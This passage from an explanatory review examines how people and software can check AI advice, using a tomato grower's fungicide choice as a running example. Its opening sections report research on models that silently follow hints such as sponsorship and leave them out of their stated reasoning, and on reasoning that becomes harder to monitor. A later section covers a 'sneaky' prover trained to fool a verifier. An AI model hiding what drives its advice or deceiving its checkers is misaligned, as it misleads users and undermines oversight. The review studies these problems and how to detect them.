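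That result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. METR counted reasoning as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. In one of its invented examples, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 and 2, then adds 7 to get 23. This counts as faithful because a reader can follow the calculation, even though the account of where it came from is false. When METR required the reasoning to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on difficult clues.

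In *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) found a similar pattern in 11 models from six families. A simple hint gave the answer directly. A complex hint might number the options A = 0, B = 1 and so on, and state that the answer is (X + D) mod 4. With X = 23 and D = 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C. With simple hints, the rate at which models silently switched to the hinted answer was 3 to 38 percentage points higher than the rate at which they chose it without a hint. With complex hints, it was at most 5 points higher.

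Dhoot and Hao point out that the models may have ignored the complex hints because they couldn't decode them, so this doesn't show that models are more honest about hard problems. The boundary also shifts as models improve. Most of the 11 models needed written working to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not.

The argument offers reassurance when a model has to work out its advice in writing, but very little when it doesn't. A spraying plan for five fields with different harvest dates probably takes several written steps, and the grower's agronomist can learn a lot from them. A model can favour a partner product without writing any steps. Sponsorship, flattery and deference to a neighbour are all simple hints, the kind of influence that models most easily follow without mentioning it.

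Zaman and Srivastava defend written reasoning on other grounds. They accept that models often leave a hint out of their reasoning, but argue that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. In one test, they replaced reasoning that omitted the hint with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in over 20% of cases, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it was incomplete.

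They also let models write many explanations of the same answer. For one small model, the chance that at least one explanation in 16 mentioned a professor's hint was close to 90%. A model that mentions the hint only one time in eight would have an 88% chance of doing so at least once in 16 attempts, so this result doesn't show that any single explanation is likely to mention it. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in metadata or a visual mark. The distinction between an incomplete explanation and a false one matters less to a grower who reads a single explanation that omits the sponsor than to someone studying the model.

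A model's reasoning may also become less informative than it is now. OpenAI stated in its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Checking the reasons themselves

Stated reasons are still useful if the grower treats them as claims about BlightStop instead of about the model. Suppose the system writes that rain doesn't wash BlightStop off after two hours, that it costs €60 per hectare, and that the label allows picking after 7 days. She can check all of this against the label and a price list, whatever made the system choose the product. If the label gives six hours instead of two, she has found a mistake that she would have missed if she had seen only the recommendation.

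If she checks the reasons and they are all true, she knows that BlightStop is a reasonable choice, but not that it is the best one. A system could write true reasons for most of the fungicides on the shelf, and she needs to see the alternatives to find out whether a cheaper one meets the same three conditions.

Maier and colleagues tested having the user ask for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. This cut the rate of recommending the sponsored flight from 46.9% to 1.0% for the ten open models and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models. Flights are an easy case, because a table with a price column makes the bad deal obvious. A grower choosing a fungicide would have to ask for the right columns, such as active ingredient, waiting period and cost per hectare. She would also have to check the entries against the product labels, since the same model fills in the table.

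## Checking advice against independent rules, simulations and proofs

A grower who compares the system's table with the product labels no longer depends on the model's explanation of its advice. Other checks have the same advantage, and software can run many of them before the advice reaches her. Each check tests only part of the advice, so she needs to know which part.

### One claim at a time

Suppose the system answers, "This is late blight, which spreads quickly in wet weather. Spray today at 2 g per litre." A checking program can split this into four claims and compare each with a trusted source. The operators choose these sources, whereas citation metrics use whatever the system cited. Here the disease guide confirms that late blight spreads quickly in wet weather, and the current product label confirms the dose, but neither confirms the diagnosis or the timing. The program should report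 the diagnosis and timing as unchecked, or the user may think the whole answer has been approved.

Splitting text into claims can introduce errors. If a label required a 7-day wait after one spray and a 14-day wait after two, a program that extracted only "wait 7 days" would lose the condition. *VeriFact* (2025) compares several methods of extracting claims and reports incomplete facts even from the best one.

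The larger problem is that the answer omits the 7-day wait. It passes because everything it takes from the documents is correct, and the grower might pick her tomatoes tomorrow. To catch the omission, someone has to list what the answer should contain.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build such lists automatically. Their program retrieves documents on a question and extracts facts from them. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. The program combines the ratings into an importance score and calculates

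weighted recall = (importance of the listed facts that the answer contains) / (importance of all listed facts)

For the fungicide, the list might contain the dose and the waiting period (importance 1 each), wearing gloves (0.75) and storing the packet away from frost (0.25). An answer that omits only the waiting period scores 2/3, or 67%, compared with 75% if all items counted equally. Even 67% looks tolerable, although the answer could lead her to sell tomatoes too soon after spraying. For pesticides, the operators would do better to have an expert write a short list and to reject any answer that omits an item.

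Unsupported claims are sometimes a bigger problem than omissions. Jafari and colleagues tested six models, most of them small. On biographies and a mixed set of writing tasks, all six did worse on recall than on precision (the share of their claims that the documents supported). But on a third set of questions, three of the six did better on recall than on precision.

In medicine, omissions seem to matter a great deal. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI recommendations on 100 real cases in which a doctor had consulted a specialist. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test, for benefit and harm. Judged against these ratings, the AI recommendations had potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a check of the written claims alone would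 have missed.

### Limits that a good average cannot offset

A rule that rejects an answer for one missing item is a hard limit, because nothing else in the answer can make up for the omission. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) applies hard limits to AI advice for people who run industrial processes. It tests the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. A system may correctly recognise that a chemical reactor is losing its cooling and still recommend an action that breaks procedure or relies on a faulty sensor.

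ADMITBench doesn't evaluate free text. The system's advice first has to become a structured record with eight parts:

- the proposed action and its settings
- the diagnosis
- the evidence and its sources
- the checks already carried out
- the system's level of authority
- its confidence
- whether the action is reversible, and what the fallback is
- the information an auditor needs to trace the decision

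The system can have one of three levels of authority. At A0, it may explain, recommend further checks or suggest calling someone more senior, but it may not issue direct instructions to operate equipment. At A1, it may propose limited corrections for a person to approve, and at A2, it may propose actions within a predefined set and fixed operating limits. So the same recommendation can pass at A1 and fail at A0. Poor evidence can reduce the system's authority during an incident, but the system can't increase it by claiming an emergency.

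The program then compares the record with a file of site-specific rules. The table's right-hand column adapts its levels to the tomato grower.

| Level | What the program tests | Tomato version (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| T0, hard limit | The record is complete and valid | The record names a product, a dose and a unit |
| T1, hard limit | The evidence is valid and current | The label is the current edition |
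| T2, hard limit | The advice addresses the hazard or refers the case upward | The advice deals with blight or sends her to an agronomist |
| T3, hard limit | Procedure and authority permit the action | The dose is 2 g per litre and picking is at least 7 days away |
| T4, hard limit | The predicted consequences are acceptable | Predicted residues at harvest are within the legal limit |
| T5, ranking only | How useful the action is compared with other permitted ones | Spraying this evening compared with tomorrow morning |
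| T6, audit only | A reviewer can reconstruct the result | The record links each figure to its source |

If a record passes T0 to T4, the program calculates an overall score:

score = 0.15 × T1 + 0.15 × T2 + 0.20 × T3 + 0.30 × T4 + 0.20 × T5

Suppose the grower plans to pick in five days and the system tells her to spray anyway. If that advice scored 0 on T3 and perfectly on every other level, the formula would give it 0.80. ADMITBench doesn't apply the formula to such a record but returns "None", which excludes the record from the ranking. A zero would be less strict because averaging over many answers could hide it, as when nine answers at 0.9 and one at 0 average 0.81.

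A system can pass without recommending a correction. If the evidence is poor, the correct advice can be to wait, verify or refer the case upward. One test case, set in a distillation column, requires the system to refer the problem to someone with more authority.

A pass means that one record satisfied one version of one site's rules. Bad advice can pass every level if the grower enters the wrong picking date or the rule file contains an old waiting period. Misra and colleagues state that a pass is not a safety certificate. They wrote both existing rule files themselves and have not yet published results for any model, so ADMITBench is more a design for a check than evidence that the check prevents accidents. Pesticide doses may be an easier place to start than chemical reactors, because the limits are already on the label.

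### Growing the crop on a computer

A simulation can estimate whether a season's plan will produce a good crop, which rules can't determine. *Agri-SAGE* (Balasubramaniam, Charan and colleagues, 2026) used APSIM to test plans for growing maize in Mandya, a semi-arid part of southern India. APSIM is a widely used program that simulates a crop's growth, water and nutrients day by day.

The system first retrieves passages from about 1,000 research papers and from official farming guidance. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, then writes a plan for the season. Software converts the plan into inputs for APSIM, including the sowing date, the dates and amounts of fertiliser and irrigation, and any mulching or tillage. APSIM simulates the season and returns the yield and measures of how short the crop was of water and nitrogen. The model uses these results to revise its plan, up to four times.

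The researchers compared this system with the fixed official plan for the region, using weather from 2015 to 2024. They tried three ways of organising the model's work. In *Plan-and-Solve*, the model criticises and revises one plan. In *Reflexion*, it also keeps notes from earlier seasons. In *Tree of Thoughts*, it compares three plans before sending one to APSIM.

| Method | Average simulated yield, 2015–2024 (kg/ha) | Example from the 2019 drought (kg/ha) |
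|---|---|---|
| Official plan | 8,110 | 7,022 |
| Reflexion | 9,002 | 7,988 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 9,045 | 8,168 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 9,262 | 8,825 |

Gains averaged 11% to 14%. In 2019, the official plan had maize sown in mid-June, so the crop reached its most sensitive stage when the drought was worst. Tree of Thoughts moved sowing to 15 May and mostly avoided the drought. The table shows a gain of 1,803 kg for that year, but the paper elsewhere gives 1,384 kg, perhaps because the larger figure comes from a single run.

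These gains probably overstate what a farmer could expect, because the system revised its 2019 plan after APSIM had run that plan through the actual weather of 2019. A farmer deciding when to sow doesn't know that a drought will come late in the season, and the official plan wasn't based on such information either. Hindsight may explain less of the gain for Tree of Thoughts, which often found its best plan on the first attempt. A fairer test would give the system only the forecasts available on the day of each decision. Balasubramaniam and colleagues leave the effect of real-time forecasts for later work.

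Even a plan made without hindsight could work in APSIM and fail in a real field. The simulations used one description of Mandya's red sandy soil, and a farmer's soil may hold less water. The model received results on yield, water and nitrogen, but not on pests or costs. Reflexion's plan for 2019 included 5,000 kg of manure per hectare, which a farmer may be unable to buy or spread in time. The study covers one crop in one region, and nobody has yet tried the plans in a field.

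A pass in APSIM shows only that a plan is feasible under the program's equations, for the soil and weather supplied. The simulation is still useful for rejecting bad plans. If the simulated maize runs out of water even under favourable assumptions, the farmer has good reason to look for another plan.

### Calculations and formal proofs

A computer can check the purely mathematical parts of advice exactly. A program can confirm that 2 g per litre comes to 30 g for a 15-litre sprayer, but not that the label rate is 2 g per litre or that the grower's tank holds 15 litres.

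Checking an answer can also take much less computation than calculating it. Suppose a system gives C as the product of two large tables of numbers (matrices), A and B. A program can check this without repeating the multiplication by choosing a random column r of zeros and ones and comparing A × (B × r) with C × r. If C is wrong, this test misses the error at most half the time, so ten independent tests all miss it less than once in 1,000 times.

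*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses what people can establish with small checks of this kind. In its example, someone reviews a conference schedule by comparing randomly chosen entries with fixed records. The reviewer must choose at random because otherwise the system could steer her towards correct entries.

If one entry in a spraying plan for 20 fields breaks the 7-day rule, checking five random entries finds the error only 25% of the time. If five entries are wrong, the same check finds at least one of them 81% of the time. Spot checks therefore work well on plans with many errors but are likely to miss a single serious mistake.

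More checks catch more errors, but they also give the reviewer more chances to reject a correct plan by mistake. If she misreads one entry in 50, a correct plan passes five checks about 90% of the time and all 20 checks about 67% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove when a review can keep the rates of accepting flawed plans and rejecting correct ones below a chosen level. They assume the reviewer's error rate is known, and they did not test human reviewers.

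A formal proof can cover cases that nobody could check one by one. For example, the operators of a scheduling program might want to know that it will never allow picking too soon, whatever dates growers enter. They would write the claim in a formal language, perhaps as

picking date − spraying date ≥ 7, for every field and every plan

A language model could then write a proof, and it wouldn't have to be reliable because a *proof assistant* would check the proof. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions by fixed rules.

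The proof establishes only the formal statement. If a grower sprays twice and the statement counts the wait from the first spraying, the program can let her pick too early even though the proof is correct. Zhang and colleagues mention the same weakness in a method that translates informal mathematical proofs for a proof assistant, since the formal theorem may not match the original claim. Someone who knows the label therefore has to read the formal statement, but may not need to read the proof, which may be far longer.

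### A second model as reviewer

Where no exact check exists, developers often ask another language model to review the answer. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one model defend its answer with three to five separate claims. A second model could accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the weakest claim. The researchers counted an answer as high-confidence if the reviewer accepted it and the first model had never changed it.

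In a test on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended its answers and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed them. The method marked 77% of answers as high-confidence, and 84.2% of these were correct, about 30 percentage points more than among the rest. With GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it, 97.6% of high-confidence answers were correct, but the method marked only 43% of answers as high-confidence.

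The reviewer has to know enough about the subject. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, the accepted answers from some weaker pairs of models were no more accurate than the rejected ones, and sometimes less accurate. A model reviewer's approval is therefore evidence of correctness only on the kinds of question where someone has measured the reviewer's accuracy.

Adding more reviewers helps less than it seems to, because models make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference answers. They estimated how many independent judges a group was worth with the formula

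effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Their main group consisted of five small models, each with two different prompts, so n was 10. The correlation was 0.21, which makes the ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. This measures how much separate evidence the votes contain, and doesn't mean that 3.5 judges would be as accurate as ten.

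Stronger models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Two independent judges who are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on 0.64% of questions. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on about 5% of questions, so when one judge is wrong, the other usually is too.

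On the same test, using models from different companies did not make their errors less correlated. The average error correlation was 0.42 among strong models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, but also among accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another kind of automatic judge.

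Some of these shared errors may actually be errors in the reference answers. If a reference answer is wrong, every judge that gets the question right appears to make the same mistake. This affects accurate judges most because they make few other errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong reference answers barely changed the correlation for their ten small judges, but this result may not hold for the strongest models.

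Combining strong and weak judge models gave more independent evidence but not always better decisions. On one dataset, a majority vote of the three strong models was right 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for a mixed group of 11. On another, the mixed group did better, 71.3% to 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the voting method on a small set of trusted examples before using it.

For the tomato grower, what the reviewing model reads probably matters more than which company made it. Three models given the superseded label may well agree on 3 g per litre, while one given the current label has a good chance of catching the mistake.

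### Training models to give checkable solutions

Solutions are easier to review if a weaker checker can follow them. *Prover-verifier training* rewards a model for writing such solutions. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tested this method at OpenAI on school mathematics problems with known answers (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024).

Researchers first trained a large model only to get the answers right. Its solutions became so hard to follow that people with 45 seconds per solution got worse at judging them. The researchers then trained a small "verifier" to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The large model, or "prover", earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then retrained the verifier with the new solutions included and repeated the process.

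Over several rounds, it became harder for the sneaky prover to fool the verifier. People also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although only the small model had checked solutions during training. They became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

The method reduced accuracy, an effect known as the "legibility tax". The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. Training worked when the verifier had been trained with about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the prover, but it failed with a ten-thousandth or when the two models were the same size.

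Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the tax by having one model solve the problem and a second "translator" model rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check, keeping the same answer. The solver alone got 57.0% of a set of school mathematics problems right, and the solver with the translator got 56.9%. Their version of the 2024 method got 22.3%. Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

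When the solver is wrong, the translator still tries to make a convincing case for the wrong answer, so the user depends on the verifier to reject it.

*Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) trains a strong model by having a weaker model take over at random points in the strong model's reasoning. The strong model receives a reward only if the weaker one can continue successfully.

Without special training, more accurate models don't necessarily write reasoning that weaker ones can use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models partial reasoning from 12 open models and measured how often the weak models reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the open models, but its reasoning ranked 11th for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was also among the most accurate, but its reasoning ranked first.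 The study left out the leading commercial models because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning.

Prover-verifier training needs many questions with known answers, because the reward depends on whether each solution is correct. Developers could use labels to write such questions about doses and waiting periods, but whether to spray today depends on a forecast and has no known answer.

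## How reasons and sources affect users' trust and decisions

Software can test much of the advice before the grower sees it, but she still decides whether to follow it. *Trust* is her attitude to the system, *reliance* is what she does with its advice, and *decision quality* is whether she does the right thing. She may distrust the system and still follow its advice to spray because she has nobody else to ask. She may also follow the advice blindly and decide well, if it happens to be right.

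Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by counting how often people accept the system's answers. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured both and found a correlation of 0.57 between them. Differences in trust accounted for about a third of the differences in acceptance (0.57² = 0.32). An experiment that finds only that explanations raised trust doesn't show whether people acted differently, or whether they should have.

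### Explanations that make checking cheap

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only if they make the advice easy to check. In their maze example, a drawn path lets the user accept the answers whose paths are valid and solve only the remaining mazes. The user and the system together can therefore do better than either alone, even when the system is less accurate than the user. Fok and Weld think a path with a tenth missing would probably help too, since it would still save most of the work.

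Most explanations that researchers have tested don't make an answer easier to check. A program that judges whether a film review is positive might highlight the words that influenced it most. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, it highlights praise for the special effects and answers "positive", but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted words make the wrong answer believable, and the user can only discover the mistake by reading the whole review, which is the work the program was supposed to save her. If the highlighted words are obviously irrelevant, the answer may still be right, and the user either wrongly rejects it or has to judge the review herself.

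To support their argument, Fok and Weld listed 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. For each one, they marked whether the explanation let the person check the system's answer and whether the person and system together did better than either alone.

| Did the explanation allow checking? | Comparisons | Pair beat both person and system |
|---|---|---|
| No | 24 | 3 |
| Yes | 5 | 5 |

In the three exceptions, the person and the AI together also did better than either alone when people saw only the recommendation and a confidence score, so the explanation may have added nothing.

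Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were public, and some of those decisions could have gone the other way. For example, two of the comparisons used written reasons for answers to multiple-choice questions on long texts, and Fok and Weld classed only the one that let people question the system as checkable. The five successes come from mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers, so the kind of task may explain the results as well as the kind of explanation does. Fok and Weld would accept part of this, since they hold that most real tasks don't allow easy checking whatever explanation comes with them.

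They also warn that in many of the experiments where explanations did improve people's decisions, the system was much better than the people, and the pair still did worse than the system alone. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and a person 70%. Anything that makes her accept more of its advice will raise her score, even an explanation with no useful content. If the system is right only 60% of the time, the same explanation will lower her score.

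### Judging the choice or the result

Many researchers count reliance as appropriate if the person accepts advice that turns out to be right and rejects advice that turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld call this *outcome-graded* reliance. They prefer *strategy-graded* reliance, which counts accepting advice as appropriate if the person can expect the system to do better than she would. For example, a person might be right 60% of the time and a system 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure and follows the system on one of the rare occasions when it fails, outcome grading counts that as overreliance, even though following it was the only sensible choice.

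Outcome grading also says little about how good the decisions are. In Fok and Weld's image-sorting example, an adviser that is right only 10% of the time lifts a person from 80% to 82%, because she can always tell when it is right. They call her Avery and compare her with Blake, who can also tell when the adviser is right but gets only 50% of the images right alone. If a is the adviser's accuracy and h the person's, the pair's accuracy is

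a + (1 − a) × h

Blake gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% of the images right. Outcome grading still gives both a perfect score, because both accept all the right advice and reject all the wrong advice.

The gain over working alone is a × (1 − h), so a checkable adviser helps weaker users more. Blake gains 5 points and Avery gains 2. The formula assumes that the adviser is as likely to be right on images the person would get wrong as on any others. Avery gains nothing if the adviser is right only on images she would have recognised anyway, but she reaches 90% if it is right only on images she would have missed. A less accurate adviser can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one if it is right on more of the images the user would get wrong.

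Strategy-graded reliance depends on what the person knows about the system. Fok and Weld mention experienced photographers, who let the camera set the exposure but override it in snow, where they know it fails. The grower could do the same if she knew that her system rarely gets a label dose wrong but often misidentifies diseases. She would accept the dose and get a second opinion on the brown patches.

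### Explanations, sources and wrong answers

Fok and Weld's survey mostly covers prediction models. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested reasons written by language models. They asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An assistant called Theta answered each question. Kim and colleagues had prepared Theta's answers in advance so that half were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

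| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages the results for right and wrong answers. When answers came without reasons or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than with right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers looked more plausible.

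Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. The rise for wrong answers was small (78.2% to 82.8%), and Kim and colleagues don't report a separate statistical test of it. Sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. This roughly fits Fok and Weld's argument, since a link to population figures lets someone check the answer, which a fluent paragraph usually doesn't.

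Readers could sometimes catch a wrong answer from the explanation alone, because three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, the answer to the question about Brazil was "yes", but the explanation gave a population of 213 million out of about 430 million, which is just under half. People still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

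Whether designers should follow the table and show sources without explanations depends on how often the assistant is right. If people treated a better assistant as they treated Theta, showing both sources and explanations would lead to more correct answers than showing only sources once the assistant was right more than 57% of the time. At 90%, people who saw both would get about 74% of questions right, and those who saw only sources would get 69%. Someone who accepted every answer would get 90%. People would probably learn to accept more answers from a better assistant, but the comparison shows that sources by themselves do little to help a person using a good system do better than the system alone.

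Explanations and sources also made people feel more certain. When Theta was wrong, people's average confidence in their own answers was 4.92 out of 7 if it gave only an answer and 5.61 if it added an explanation and sources. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 26%. A grower who reads a well-argued but wrong recommendation with three links under it may therefore not ask the question that would have exposed the mistake.

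### How often people open the sources

Sources can only help people check AI advice if people open them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people clicked on at least one link in 22% to 28% of the cases that had links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link and 45 clicked every time.

When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a source link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. They also spent about twice as long on each question (2.1 minutes against 1.1, averaged over right and wrong answers). People who click may be more careful in other ways, so the links may not have caused the whole difference. People who opened a source still got most of these questions wrong, even though the sources tended to be accurate and Kim and colleagues had confirmed that they were real and relevant. Searching three web pages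 for one fact may take too long.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, found similar behaviour with real products. They asked 12 students to put questions to nine assistants and judge the answers' accuracy, without mentioning the references. For every assistant, the students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most assistants, including some with poor references. This evidence is preliminary because the study involved 12 students at one university and used models from July 2025 that companies have since replaced.

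People describe themselves as more careful than their click rates suggest. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI chatbots at least once a month. 947 said they check some of the chatbot's answers but not all, 39 said they never check and 14 said they always do. Their most common methods were searching the web and looking at the sources the chatbot provided. These answers are consistent with the click rates, because someone who opens one source in ten does check some answers. But an operator who relied on the survey would overestimate how many mistakes users will catch.

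The setting also affects how often people check sources. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and they opened sources in 64% of the cases where sources were available. One participant was working out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong, and the participant noticed only after looking at the sources. People probably check more when a researcher is watching. They may also check more when the answer matters to them, but the 308 people in the experiment received $3.75 whether or not they answered correctly.

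### Confidence labels

If users rarely open sources, designers might tell them which answers need checking. Warren and colleagues tested several ways of doing this. They began by interviewing eight people aged 16 to 29, who all wanted chatbots to indicate confidence but disagreed about what a confidence rating would mean. Some took "85%" as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that a confident chatbot had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

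Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about how to care for a snake plant, how fast a pushed block accelerates, or what dose of labetalol to take for high blood pressure. Half of the versions were wrong. The wrong gardening answer recommended watering the plant every day, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Each answer came with a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent confidence message, source icons with or without wording such as "Plant experts agree", or nothing. People rated the answer and then learned whether it was right.

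The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of variation in people's ratings that a factor explains, after removing what the other factors explain.

| Factor | Perceived accuracy | Trust before learning the truth | Trust after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of indicator | 0.2% | 0.3% | No significant effect |
| Whether the answer was right | 0.7% | 0.2% | 48.5% |
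| Topic | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% |

The type of indicator hardly mattered. The sample was large enough that even a tiny difference could be statistically significant, but no two types differed significantly in perceived accuracy after Warren and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

The second row is more worrying because people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 3 means "partially accurate" and 4 "mostly accurate", they rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, high confidence raised the rating from 3.62 to 3.77, about as much as being right did. A high-confidence label on a wrong answer therefore roughly cancelled the small difference people could detect on their own. A label can help only if the system is right more often when it shows high confidence, and users cannot tell whether it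 is.

People trusted medical answers less than the others, with or without an indicator, which suggests that they are warier when the stakes are higher. Trust rose by about 0.5 points when an answer proved right and fell by 1.4 when it proved wrong, and high confidence led to larger falls overall. The grower, though, may never learn that an answer was wrong, because the tomatoes look the same whether she picks them after 3 days or 7.

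The participants looked at a picture of someone else's conversation and had no decision to make. They couldn't open a source or act on the advice, so the experiment measured their first impressions but not what people would do. The effects might be larger when people use a chatbot for their own problems.

### Passages instead of explanations

Several of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted the chatbot to quote the relevant words from its source so they wouldn't have to search a whole page. Irons and colleagues tested whether such passages help. They had a language model extract facts from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. They replaced 30% of the model's answers with plausible wrong ones and asked 162 people to judge each answer. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best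 matched the answer in a word search, and the last saw an explanation from the same language model.

| What people saw | Time per answer | Judged correctly | Accepted | Wrong answers accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% |

The estimates in the last column are calculated from the two columns before it. Out of every 100 answers, 70 were right and 30 were wrong. People who saw explanations accepted 86.5 of the 100, so they must have accepted at least 16.5 wrong answers. Together with their overall accuracy of 80.8%, this means they accepted about 18 of the 30 wrong answers, or 60%.

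The three groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, because the explanation group made up for the wrong answers it accepted by rejecting almost none of the right ones. By the same calculation, people who saw passages rejected about 16% of right answers, compared with 9% for the full article and 2% for explanations. Irons and colleagues suggest that people tended to reject an answer when the passages didn't show whether it was right. For advice on pesticide doses, rejecting a right answer is safer than accepting a wrong one.

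People didn't rate the explanations as more trustworthy than the passages, but they trusted the system more when they saw explanations (5.4 out of 7) than when they saw passages (4.3). The explanations seem to have made the answers more credible.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to explanations. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but the same model wrote the explanations, and it was told to justify each answer. It sometimes explained why the answer was wrong anyway. A model told to look for mistakes, or to give the case for and against, might have led to fewer errors. The group with explanations also couldn't open the article. In a real system, a user could read the explanation first and then the source if something seemed odd.

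A passage may not be enough when the answer is a list or a summary, such as all the threats to an animal, because three paragraphs may leave some items out. People did best with the full article for these answers, although its advantage over passages could have been due to chance. For the grower, the row of the label that gives the dose and the waiting period is probably enough, but it wouldn't be enough for a season's spraying plan.

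### Mapping every claim

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits an answer and its source papers into separate claims and matches the two sets. It marks claims in the answer that no paper supports, and claims in the papers that the answer left out. Readers can't find these omissions by checking the answer's citations.

In a test of PaperTrail, 26 researchers at NASA edited two drafts that a language model had written about four papers on Mars missions. Each used PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary source citations for the other.

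| Average | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Perceived usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail made the researchers trust the model less but did not significantly change how much of its text they kept. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that people may have been too busy learning a new interface to act on their doubts, with about 20 minutes for each task. Usability fell significantly, and some participants found the interface cluttered.

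The result also depends on how they measured reliance. They counted the words a person added, deleted or replaced between the draft and the final version:

reliance = 1 − (number of word edits / length of the longer version)

The count leaves out common words such as "the". If someone changes 50 of the 200 remaining words, reliance is 0.75. But a researcher who found the one false number in a draft and corrected it would score 0.995, almost the same as someone who changed nothing. A researcher who rewrote every sentence but kept the false number would score close to 0. So the experiment shows that people didn't rewrite more, but it doesn't show whether they corrected more errors. The experiment was also small. Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 of the 38 participants, some because the system responded too slowly for them to use it properly.

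### Highlighting doubtful words and deciding first

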